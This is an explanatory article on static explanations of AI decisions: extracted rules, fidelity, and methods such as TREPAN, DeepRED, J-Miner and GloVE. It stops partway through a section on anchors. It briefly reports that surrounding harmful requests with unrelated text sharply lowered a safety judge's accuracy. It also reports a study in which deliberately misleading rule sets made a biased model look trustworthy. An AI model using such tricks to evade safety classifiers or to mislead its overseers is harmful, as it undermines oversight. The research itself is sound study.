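# Static explanations of AI decisions: extracted rules, image saliency maps, text highlights and influential training examples

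## What a static explanation is

A static explanation of an AI decision is an output that accounts for one of a model's predictions, or for the model's behaviour as a whole, and does not change in response to feedback from its reader. It may be a list of if-then rules, a heat map over a photograph, a text with some words highlighted, or a selection of the model's training examples. People use them to look for errors and bias in a model and to decide how much to rely on it.

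The methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the research field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) reviews more than 50 surveys of the field. It traces the field's central idea, a program whose reasoning people can follow, to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy, and the name XAI to 2004. Interest rose with the spread of neural networks, which are hard to understand, and again after May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation drew attention to a "right of explanation".

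The term "static" comes from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020), which describes an IBM Research software toolkit. It contrasts static explanations, which do not respond to the reader's questions, with interactive ones, which let the reader drill down or ask for a different type of explanation, for instance in a dialogue, until satisfied. A heat map that a program recomputes for every new photograph is still static, because the reader cannot change a given map by asking about it. Most of the literature covered static explanations when IBM built its toolkit, and *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported the same five years later. In May 2026, *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) still described the typical explanation as an artifact shown to users. Researchers have begun to measure what readers lose when they cannot ask questions.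 In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) had half of their 120 participants discuss static explanations with an expert, while the other half only read about them. Only the participants who talked to the expert understood the explanations better afterwards.

### Models, scores and gradients

A model, in the plain sense of Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, is a mathematical construct that takes in data and returns an output. Its inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a message or the income of a loan applicant. Its parameters are the numbers inside the construct that training sets. One example in the glossary is a model with three features:

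y = 7 − 2.5·x1 − 1.2·x2 + 1.4·x3

In the function y = 7 − 2.5x1 − 1.2x2 + 1.4x3, the parameters are 7, −2.5, −1.2 and 1.4. For the input x1 = 4, x2 = −10, x3 = 5, the output is 7 − 10 + 12 + 7 = 16, and anyone can see what each feature contributed. A neural network is also a function with learned parameters, but a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Nobody can follow that many by eye, so people use separate methods to explain the predictions.

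Many models that sort things into classes first compute a number, called a score, and then use it to reach a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam model whose score is a probability. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 marks both as spam, while a threshold of 0.95 marks only the first. A person, not the training process, sets the threshold. When there are many classes, as in naming the object in a photograph, the model usually computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. In both cases, a change to the input can change the score a lot without changing the decision, so explaining a score is different from explaining a decision.

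Training uses examples with known answers, called labels, and a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions are from those labels. A spam model usually uses log loss. If an email is spam and the model gives it probability p, the loss is −ln(p), which is about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99 and about 0.67 for a prediction of 0.51. The training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss over the training examples. After training, those examples affect predictions only through the parameters they helped to set.

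In most methods that explain a prediction, a gradient is the rate at which the score changes with an input. In the glossary's three-feature model, raising x3 by 1 raises the output by 1.4, so the gradient with respect to x3 is 1.4; with respect to x1 it is −2.5. These rates are the same for every input because the model is a weighted sum. In a neural network they differ from one input to the next, and each describes only small changes around that input. Gradients are attractive because they take little computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that one or a few passes through the network yield the gradients for all features at once, whereas changing the features one at a time takes at least one run of the model per feature. Training also uses gradients, but these measure how the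 loss changes with the model's parameters. Methods that trace a prediction back to training examples often use these gradients of the loss.

### Four families of explanation

Arya and colleagues arranged explanation methods in a small decision tree, in which each branching is a choice for the person who wants an explanation. That person chooses between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining a dataset and explaining a model. An explanation of a model can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, describing how the entire model behaves. The next choice is between a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, and a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. The tree also includes self-explaining models, which output a reason along with each prediction. The post hoc branches end in the forms an explanation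 can take, including features, samples and surrogates. A surrogate is a second, simpler model that approximates the one being explained.

| Explanation | Place in the taxonomy of Arya and colleagues | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted rules | static, model, global, post hoc, surrogate | Under which conditions does the model reach each decision? |
| Image saliency maps | static, model, local, post hoc, features | Which pixels or regions of this image mattered to the score? |
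| Text highlights | static, model, local, post hoc, features | Which words of this text mattered to the score? |
| Influential training examples | static, model, local, post hoc, samples | Which training data shaped this output? |

Arya and colleagues, who made the toolkit, use the example of a bank to show how the choice of explanation depends on the reader. An executive who wants to know whether the lending model generally relies on sensible factors can use a surrogate of the whole model. Bob, whose application the bank has refused, needs an explanation based on the features of his own profile. A loan officer who wants to check the approval of another customer, Alice, can look at similar applicants whom the bank also approved. Arya and colleagues classify these similar cases under samples, together with influential training examples, but an applicant who closely resembles Alice may have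 had little effect on the model's parameters. Influence, in the stricter sense, is the estimated change in the model's output if a training example had carried more or less weight, or had been missing from the data.

For images and texts, the usual output is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the score. These numbers form a saliency map when drawn over an image. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the most common highlight explanation as a list of scores a1 to an, one for each of the n tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. Zhang, Han and colleagues compare this feature attribution with data attribution, which gives a number to each training example, and argue that the two share their main techniques. For example, a researcher can delete part of an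 image and see how the score changes, or delete a training example, retrain the model and compare the results.

An attribution carries less information than many readers suppose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, treats attribution as one narrow kind of explanation, distinct from rules and examples, and warns against reading it causally. Most of the methods compute associations relative to a reference set of inputs. A large number next to "income" on Bob's refusal therefore does not by itself establish how the prediction would change if his income rose.

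The families also overlap. Rules can be local. *Methods Overview* describes anchors, which are rules that state which feature values keep a single prediction the same however the others vary. Some text models choose the words they highlight as part of making the prediction, which puts them on the self-explaining branch. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small surrogate model around one prediction and reports the surrogate's weights as attributions, so it belongs under two headings. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers with taxonomies and found such overlaps throughout, often hidden by diagrams that present the categories as mutually exclusive. Speith thought that sorting by result, into feature importance, surrogate models and examples, was most useful for people choosing a method for an application. The four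 families here follow that approach but separate images from text.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Human judges can rate plausibility but not faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, and called for faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than judged as present or absent.

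An explanation can also be useful without reflecting the model's reasoning. In one hypothetical example, a text classifier's "explanation" highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result. Sun therefore counts utility, whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a third quality to measure separately.

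Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness and easier to measure. It applies to explanations that can themselves make decisions, such as rule sets, and is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same decision. Even a rule set with 98% fidelity may reach its decisions for entirely different reasons than the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal in the data. The model answers 1 whenever x2 is at least 0. The rule "answer 1 if x1 is at least 0" has perfect fidelity, even though it relies on x1, which the model never uses.

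Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a realistic case from the records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. They asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, and objected most to race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani trained a model that used race and gender and left out the two features the students most wanted. They then produced a rule set to explain the model that included jail time and missed court dates but not race or gender. Because other features carry much of the same information, this rule set still matched the model's decisions 98.2% of the time.

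In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model's real rules said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rule set. The groups were small, about ten people each, but the gap is very wide, and the other two rule sets help explain it. One included race and gender as well as the two wanted features and had a fidelity of 98.9%, but only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. The other contained none of the four features, and over 70% trusted the model. Fidelity was nearly the same in every group, so the students' trust depended on whether race and gender appeared. The misleading rules were plausible but unfaithful, and the students could not tell this from the high fidelity figure. They trusted the model even though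 the instructions had said that the explanations were correlational and not causal.

Accurate information can also distract. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged a biased model that made decisions about bar exam candidates. The researchers varied how much information they showed, adding accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's feature scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair.

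### A spam filter with three words

With a real neural network it is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody has an independent account of what the network did. A model small enough to write out in full removes that difficulty. Take a spam filter that checks a message for three words. Let x1 be 1 if the message contains "free" and 0 if it does not, and let x2 and x3 do the same for "prize" and "click". The score is

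s = 2·x1·x2 + x3

and the filter flags the message as spam when s is at least 2. The parameters are the 2 in front of the product and an unwritten 1 in front of x3. There are eight possible inputs.

| "free" (x1) | "prize" (x2) | "click" (x3) | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not flagged |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | not flagged |
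| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not flagged |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | flagged |

The words "free" and "prize" together add 2 to the score, which is enough to flag the message, but either one alone adds nothing. The table is a complete record of the filter's behaviour, but it does not show the messages from which a developer might have learned the two parameters. Many different training sets could have led to the same filter.

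The word "click" behaves differently. Adding it to a message raises the score by 1, whatever else the message contains, but never changes the decision. The score goes either from 0 to 1, which is still below the threshold of 2, or from 2 to 3, when the filter has already flagged the message. If a person had set the threshold at 1, "click" alone would be enough to flag a message. With the threshold at 2, an account of the score has to include "click", but an account of the decision that did so would include a word that made no difference.

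## Extracting rules that describe a whole model

A rule set for a whole model is a global explanation in the form of if-then statements or a decision tree. A person can apply it by hand to any input and compare the result with the model's decision. Researchers were already extracting such rules from neural networks in the early 1990s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the division of methods that is still in use, based on how much of the network's interior a method uses. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units from the network's weights. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its decisions and learn rules from these pairs, without using the interior. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

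A pedagogical method works on any model that returns decisions, including one that a company offers only over the internet. A decompositional method needs the model's weights, but it can describe what a particular hidden unit (one between the inputs and the output) contributes.

### M-of-N rules: reading the units

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. When the inputs are all close to 0 or 1, the simplest way to describe the unit logically is to write an if-then rule for each set of active inputs that is just enough to activate it. The list soon becomes too long to read. A unit that needs any 5 of 10 equally weighted inputs would take 252 rules. An M-of-N rule replaces them all with "if at least 5 of these 10 conditions hold".

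Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built a method for extracting rules in this form. They translated rules written by experts into a network, trained the network on examples to correct the experts' mistakes, and then extracted the corrected rules.

The extraction processes the network one unit at a time. It sorts the weights entering a unit into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with the average of its group. It deletes any group that cannot affect whether the unit becomes active. It then keeps the weights fixed and retrains the thresholds to correct the small errors that averaging caused. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule to the M-of-N form where possible.

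Suppose a unit has five inputs with weights 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and a threshold of 7. The method groups the first three weights, which average 4, and the last two, which average 0.25. One active input from the first group contributes 4, and two contribute 8. The second group can add at most 0.5, which is not enough to raise 4 above 7, so the method deletes that group. The resulting rule is that the unit activates if at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are active.

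The three-word spam filter can also be written as a network. Let a hidden unit h be 1 if at least 2 of the words "free" and "prize" are present, and 0 otherwise. The score is then s = 2h + x3, where x3 stands for "click", and the filter flags a message when s is at least 2. The two output weights fall into separate groups. "Click" adds at most 1 to the score, which is too little to flag a message when h is 0 and unnecessary when h is 1, so the method deletes it. The two remaining rules are "flag if h" and "h if at least 2 of free and prize", which combine into "if free and prize, then flag". This rule matches the filter on all eight possible inputs.

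Towell and Shavlik tested their approach on problems from molecular biology. They reported that the extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and did better than rules from earlier extraction methods. The shorter paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* also describes these tests. However, their networks were favourable cases because each began as a set of expert rules, so many hidden units had a meaning before training started.

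The hidden units in an ordinary network seldom have such meanings. Thrun raised this objection in 1994 in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. When a network spreads its information over many units, a single unit does not stand for any clear condition, so a reader learns little from a rule about it. One could require developers to build networks that suit rule extraction, but that would exclude most existing networks, and researchers often credited spread-out representations with the networks' ability to handle new inputs.

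### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

A pedagogical method avoids this problem because it doesn't use the hidden units. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the best-known early example, TREPAN, which produces a decision tree. In his doctoral thesis on the method, Craven (1996) treated extraction as the task of learning the network's behaviour.

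Programs that grow decision trees normally work from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test in the tree divides the examples among its branches, so after a few levels there may be only a handful left for choosing the next test. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and running the network to label them.

The algorithm begins with the training inputs and replaces their true labels with the network's decisions. At each node, where the tree might branch, it checks whether it has enough examples. If not, it generates more inputs that satisfy all the tests above the node, drawing feature values from their distribution in the training data, and gets the network's decision for each. It then looks for the test that best separates the decisions. It starts with the best single condition, tries adding others to form an M-of-N test, and keeps the additions that improve the separation.

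TREPAN chooses which node to split next by computing

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that few inputs reach can wait, and so can one where the tree is nearly always right. The program stops when the remaining nodes almost certainly contain only one decision each, or when the tree reaches a size that the user has set.

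If all eight inputs to the spam filter are equally common, "click" is useless as a first test because the filter flags one input in four whether or not the word is present. "Free" is better because the filter flags none of the four inputs without it, which gives that branch a fidelity of 1 and a priority of 0. The filter flags two of the four inputs with "free", so a single answer for that branch can be right only half the time, and its priority is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. TREPAN would split that branch on "prize" and finish with an exact tree. An M-of-N test, "at least 2 of free and prize", would do the same in one step.

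Craven and Shavlik found that the trees agreed closely with the networks while remaining readable, and that the method worked on networks that were large for 1995. But the tree contains no information about how a network reaches its decisions, because two networks with entirely different weights but the same decisions would yield the same tree.

### Rules for deep networks

Networks now have many hidden layers, each taking its inputs from the layer below. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracted M-of-N rules from deep image networks one layer at a time and measured the rules' accuracy and complexity. DeepRED (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) is designed to combine the layers into one set of rules about the inputs.

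DeepRED works backwards from the network's output. It first grows a decision tree that predicts the network's decision from the activations of the last hidden layer (the numbers its units compute). This tree tests conditions such as "unit 3 is above 0.4". For each condition, DeepRED records whether each training example meets it, then grows a new tree that predicts this from the activations of the layer below. It repeats this until the conditions are on the inputs. Then it substitutes the rules from lower layers into those from upper layers and removes any that are self-contradictory or redundant.

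Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, describe a related system and demonstrate it on a tiny network that computes "exclusive or", which should output 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers, a lower one with four units and an upper one with two. A single condition on the upper layer is enough to predict the output, which is 0 if the first unit's activation is at most −0.372 and 1 otherwise. The system then has to find rules for that condition in terms of the four lower units, and a set of rules for each new condition in terms of the inputs.

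In larger networks, this procedure can quickly increase the number of rules. Suppose a rule has two conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition needs three alternative rules one layer down, each with two conditions. Substitution combines every alternative for the first condition with every alternative for the second, giving 3 × 3 = 9 rules with four conditions each. If the same happens one layer further down, each of those nine rules becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules, for a total of 729 with eight conditions each. Removing duplicates and contradictions helps, but the number can still grow exponentially.

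Trieu and Son keep the rules for each layer separate instead of substituting them. In the same example this takes only 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 rules, but a reader has to work through two layers of conditions on hidden units to get from an input to a decision. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik introduced in 2021, learns rules that predict the network's decision from that layer's activations. It then learns rules that predict directly from the inputs whether the conditions of each of those rules hold, skipping the layers in between, and pools the results from all layers. ECLAIRE is much faster than DeepRED, but its final rules don't show how each layer feeds the next.

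An exact description can be very long, even without any substitution. Thrun developed a method for proving rules correct. To test "if the inputs lie in this range, the answer is A", the method assumes that some input in the range gets a different answer, then calculates the values each unit in the network could then take. If no values are possible, the rule has no exceptions. He applied it to a network that modelled a five-jointed robot arm and predicted which positions would make the arm hit the table.

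Some of the proven rules were very general. One of them needed only upper limits on two joint angles to guarantee a safe position, and it covered 17.1% of all positions. But the rules for positions close to the table were narrow, and their number grew quickly:

| Number of rules | Share of arm positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule describes a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules could cover every position. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules would ever exist for arbitrary networks, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". Most later methods produce approximate rules to keep the list short, so it is necessary to measure how closely the rules match the network.

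### What a fidelity figure means

The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree. On the spam filter, "if free and prize, then flag" has a fidelity of 100%. The rule "if free, then flag" is wrong about the two inputs that contain "free" but not "prize", so its fidelity is 6 out of 8, or 75%. The rule "never flag" is also wrong about only two inputs, so its fidelity is 75% too, even though it uses neither of the two relevant words.

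"Never flag" is the majority baseline, which always gives the model's most common decision. A fidelity figure means little without this baseline, which can be very high in real data because one decision is often much more common than the other. Suppose the filter and the rules stay the same, but the mix of messages changes so that of 1,000 messages, 30 contain both "free" and "prize", 20 contain "free" but not "prize", and 950 contain neither. "Never flag" now has a fidelity of 97%, and "if free, then flag" has 98%.

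One remedy is class-balanced fidelity, which is calculated by measuring fidelity separately for each decision the model can make and averaging the results. "Never flag" agrees with the filter on none of the flagged messages and all of the others, so it scores 50% in any mailbox. "If free, then flag" scores 83% when all eight inputs are equally common and 99% in the mailbox of 1,000 messages, where only 20 messages contain "free" without "prize". Its score would fall if people sent more messages like those 20.

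Fidelity also differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a decision matches the true label. If a message with "free" but no "prize" is spam, the filter misses it and the rule "if free, then flag" catches it. The rule then detects spam more accurately than the filter, but it misdescribes how the filter behaves. When there are two possible decisions, a model with accuracy a and rules with accuracy b can have any fidelity from a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|. For example, a model and a rule set that are each 90% accurate may agree on all inputs or on only 80% of them.

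These limits matter when reading *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), which searches for rules with a genetic algorithm. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and randomly alters them over 200 generations, and favours those that agree most often with a neural network. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and made predictions from three medical datasets. Adding brevity as a second goal made the rule sets much shorter. On one version of the diabetes data, the average number of conditions fell from 103 to 6, while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

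The paper's tables report accuracy on the true labels rather than fidelity. In one test on breast cancer cases with extreme measurements, which the network had not seen in training, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that rules capture general principles and ignore noise. They may be right, and a hospital might reasonably prefer the rules. But the 15-point gap means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15% of these cases, so the rules were a poor account of what the network would do on unusual patients.

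The same study also extracted rules without the original data, by running the network on random inputs. These rules were usually less accurate on real patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network behaves erratically on combinations of values that were rare or absent in its training data, and that the rules copied this behaviour. Any method that generates its own inputs involves a choice between inputs that resemble real data and inputs that cover the full range of the model's behaviour.

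### Rules for language models that classify text

Language models pose a further difficulty because it is not obvious what a rule's conditions should test. Testing for particular words is the natural choice and works for some tasks, but a model can recognise an insult or a complaint in more wordings than a short list of words can cover.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take their rules' conditions from inside the model. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, each to make one yes-or-no decision, such as whether a text message is spam or a comment is toxic. As the model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. It does so by estimating, from 1,000 passages of ordinary text, how a change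 in that state usually affects the final layer, where the model chooses its output.

J-Miner then builds a rule in four steps:

1. In each of the last ten layers, at each token of the message, it keeps the three vocabulary entries with the highest scores. It discards those that name the task or the answer, such as "spam" or "positive", and pools the rest into one list for the message.
2. Each remaining entry becomes a variable, which is 1 if the entry is on the message's list and 0 if it is not. J-Miner drops variables that are 1 for fewer than 3% of messages.
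3. It ranks the variables by how differently they behave under the two decisions. If "cash" is on the list for 70% of the messages that the classifier marks as spam and for 10% of the others, its gap is 0.6.
4. It takes the variables with the largest gaps, usually 16, and fits a rule that imitates the classifier's decisions. The main version adds up a weight for every variable that is 1, plus a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0. Another version combines at most five conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

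The ranking is justified because the best single-variable rule has a class-balanced fidelity of ½ + ½ × gap, so a gap of 0.6 gives 80%. Picking the 16 best individual variables does not guarantee the best set of 16, but finding that set is computationally infeasible in general. For pairs, Gao and colleagues could check every combination, and the best pairs did only one percentage point better than J-Miner's on new messages.

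They compared the rules with the majority baseline and with rules of the same form whose 16 conditions tested for actual words in the message. All figures measure fidelity on messages that J-Miner had not used to build its rules.

| Task | Majority baseline | 16 literal words | 1 internal variable | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
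| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Average | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% |

For spam, rules that use literal words do almost as well as rules that use internal variables, since spam messages tend to repeat the same words. For toxicity, the literal-word rules barely beat the majority baseline, and internal variables add almost 30 points. Sarcasm is difficult for every kind of rule. Even with 16 internal variables, the rule disagrees with the classifier on a quarter of the headlines. Larger models and models from other companies gave similar results on four of the tasks, with fidelities between 77% and 95%.

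Most of this agreement comes from inputs that the classifiers get right. The six classifiers made a total of 281 errors on the test messages. The J-Miner rules reproduced 186 of these errors (66.2%), and the literal-word rules reproduced 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. Someone who used the J-Miner rules to predict a classifier's errors would therefore miss about a third of them, even though the rules' average fidelity is nearly 89%.

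Gao and colleagues also kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's decisions. Average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%, and the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. This suggests that the rules reproduce errors mainly because of their variables rather than their fitted weights. J-Miner takes the variables from the classifier's own states, so if the classifier has represented a message wrongly, the variables usually contain the same mistake.

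Language models can also write the rules. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that judge whether a request is harmful. Its method, GloVE, first explains many individual decisions, for example "harmful because of a request to make a weapon, despite the video game context". One language model proposes the concepts in each explanation, and another checks them against the words in the request that most affected the judge's decision. GloVE then groups similar concepts, gives each group a common label, and turns the result into rules for the judge as a whole.

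On seven collections of requests, the rules agreed with one judge, Granite Guardian, on 71% to 98% of decisions, and with another, Llama Guard, on 57% to 97%. Gajcin and colleagues don't report how often always predicting the judge's most common decision would agree with it, and that baseline is needed to interpret these figures. Two of the collections with the highest agreement, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, consist of harmful requests, so a rule of "always harmful" would agree almost perfectly with any judge that labels nearly all of them harmful. Llama Guard's figures of 57% and 60% come from collections that mix harmful and harmless requests.

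A similar objection applies to a test of robustness. When the researchers placed requests from one collection between unrelated passages, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of the GloVE rules rose by 4. The researchers count this as a strength of the rules. But as an explanation of Granite Guardian, the rules are missing something important, because they don't show that unrelated text can mislead it.

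In a user study, 18 colleagues of the researchers saw rules from either GloVE or an older, word-based method and predicted a judge's decisions on ten requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with the older method, which was not a statistically significant difference, but they found GloVE's rules more useful. No group worked without rules, so the study doesn't show whether either kind helped.

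### Rules for parts of a language model

Other researchers have gone back to reading the weights, but to explain something much smaller than a whole decision. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the one it is processing. The researchers first split each head's output into features, which are patterns of numbers that become active in certain texts. People usually describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and guessing what they have in common. Friedman and colleagues wanted to derive the description from the weights instead.

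Two numbers computed from the weights determine how an earlier token affects a feature. The attention score measures how strongly the current token attends to the earlier one. The value score measures how much the earlier token raises or lowers the feature's activation when it receives attention. Combining these scores gives three kinds of rules.

A skip-gram rule describes a pair of tokens that need not be adjacent. For example, one feature in the first layer activates at "then" if "If" came earlier in the text. An absence rule describes something that prevents activation. Another feature activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. A head's attention across all tokens adds up to a fixed total. The token "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" but a value score of about zero, so it reduces the attention on "://" and weakens the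 feature. A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. For example, one feature activates more strongly as the word "games" appears more often.

Absence rules are hard to discover from examples, because a person who looks only at texts that activate the web-address feature will not see those where "twitter" suppresses it. They are also common, and Friedman and colleagues put their share among first-layer features at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. To confirm the effect, they added one to four copies of the distracting token to the start of texts that had activated a feature, and the feature's activation fell further with each copy.

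For more than half of the features, about 100 skip-gram rules predicted fairly well whether the feature would be active. The researchers acknowledge that the test was lenient, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts that did not activate it at all, and left out the borderline cases. In later layers, the rules do worse and need more terms. The inputs to a head in the first layer correspond to single tokens, so rules can refer to them directly. In later layers, the inputs are themselves features of earlier layers, so writing a rule in terms of tokens means substituting one set of rules into another, and the rules grow as they do in DeepRED. The method also assumes that one feature per token decides the outcome, although several may interact, for instance when the distance between the tokens also matters.

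The number of rules is a problem even when each rule is easy to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers split the output of each into up to 2,048 features, or about 295,000 in total. At 100 rules per feature, describing the attention heads alone would take about 29 million rules.

### When the conditions are internal readouts

In the network version of the spam filter, the rule "flag if h" has perfect fidelity but explains very little to a reader who does not know what h is. Only the second rule, "h if free and prize", connects the decision to the message. J-Miner produces rules of the first kind and names h with a word. These rules are usually not about words in the message, although the names make them look that way. On average, the word that names a variable appears in the message in only 9.8% of the cases in which the variable is 1.

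Gao and colleagues give the example of the review "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The variable "amazing" is 1 because the lens produces that word at the token "soooo". The variables "bad" and "worse" are also 1, and their negative weights outweigh the weight of "amazing", so the rule correctly predicts that the classifier will classify the review as negative. A person can follow this addition, but the rule doesn't explain why "soooo" led to "amazing", a step that took place inside the network the rule was supposed to explain.

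A rule can have high fidelity even if its variables don't have readable names. When the researchers replaced the Jacobian lens with a simpler one, 40 of the 64 variables had names that were word fragments or came from other scripts, such as Arabic or Chinese, but average fidelity on four tasks rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.8%. The names help a person form a hypothesis about a variable, which then needs to be tested separately.

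In one such test, Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the rule's total for each suitable message, deleted the words at which the lens had produced it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. The score did so in 51% to 74% of messages, depending on the task, which was on average 12 percentage points more often than after deleting the same number of random words. The variables are therefore connected, but only loosely, to words that affect the classifier's score. Deleting words can also change several variables at once, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one variable.

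The variables seem to do more than restate the classifier's verdict. Rules that used only one middle layer had a fidelity of 83% to 89% on three tasks. At that layer, reading the verdict directly from the position where the classifier will give its answer matched the final decision only 55% to 60% of the time, so the variables were available before the verdict had formed at that position. However, the classifier may already have judged individual phrases elsewhere in the message, and the variables could reflect those judgements. J-Miner selects them for their association with the verdict, and excluding the answer words does not remove this concern, because "worse" may simply be how a negative judgement appears through the lens.

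In a last experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the rules fixed and trained a separate, much smaller language model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone. It predicted all 16 correctly for only 18% of the messages, but applying the rules to its predictions raised average fidelity to the classifier from 88.8% to 91.1%. When they also trained the small model to imitate the classifier's decisions, its predictions of the variables matched the classifier's internal states less well overall, but fidelity rose again, to 93.3%.

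## Rules that explain a single decision

A rule set for a whole model has to cover every input, so it tends to be either very long or partly wrong. A rule for one decision can be shorter because it only has to hold for inputs that share certain features with the one being explained. For example, one model that predicted whether borrowers would repay almost always predicted a bad loan when the credit score was 649 or lower, whatever else the application contained, so that single condition was enough to explain some refusals.

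### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that explains a single decision with a rule, called an anchor, using only the model's decisions and no access to its internals. An anchor is a set of input features that, when kept fixed, almost always keeps the decision the same even if the other features change. For example, one sentiment model classified the review "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the pair of words "not" and "bad".

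Two numbers describe such a rule, and both depend on a collection of altered versions of the input:

- precision is the share of the altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original;
- coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule.

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. If several rules pass, the one with the highest coverage is best, because it applies most widely.

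Suppose the three-word spam filter has flagged a message that contains "free", "prize" and "click". The altered inputs are the eight possible combinations of these words being present or absent, all equally likely.

| Words the rule requires | Inputs covered | Of these, flagged | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| click | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
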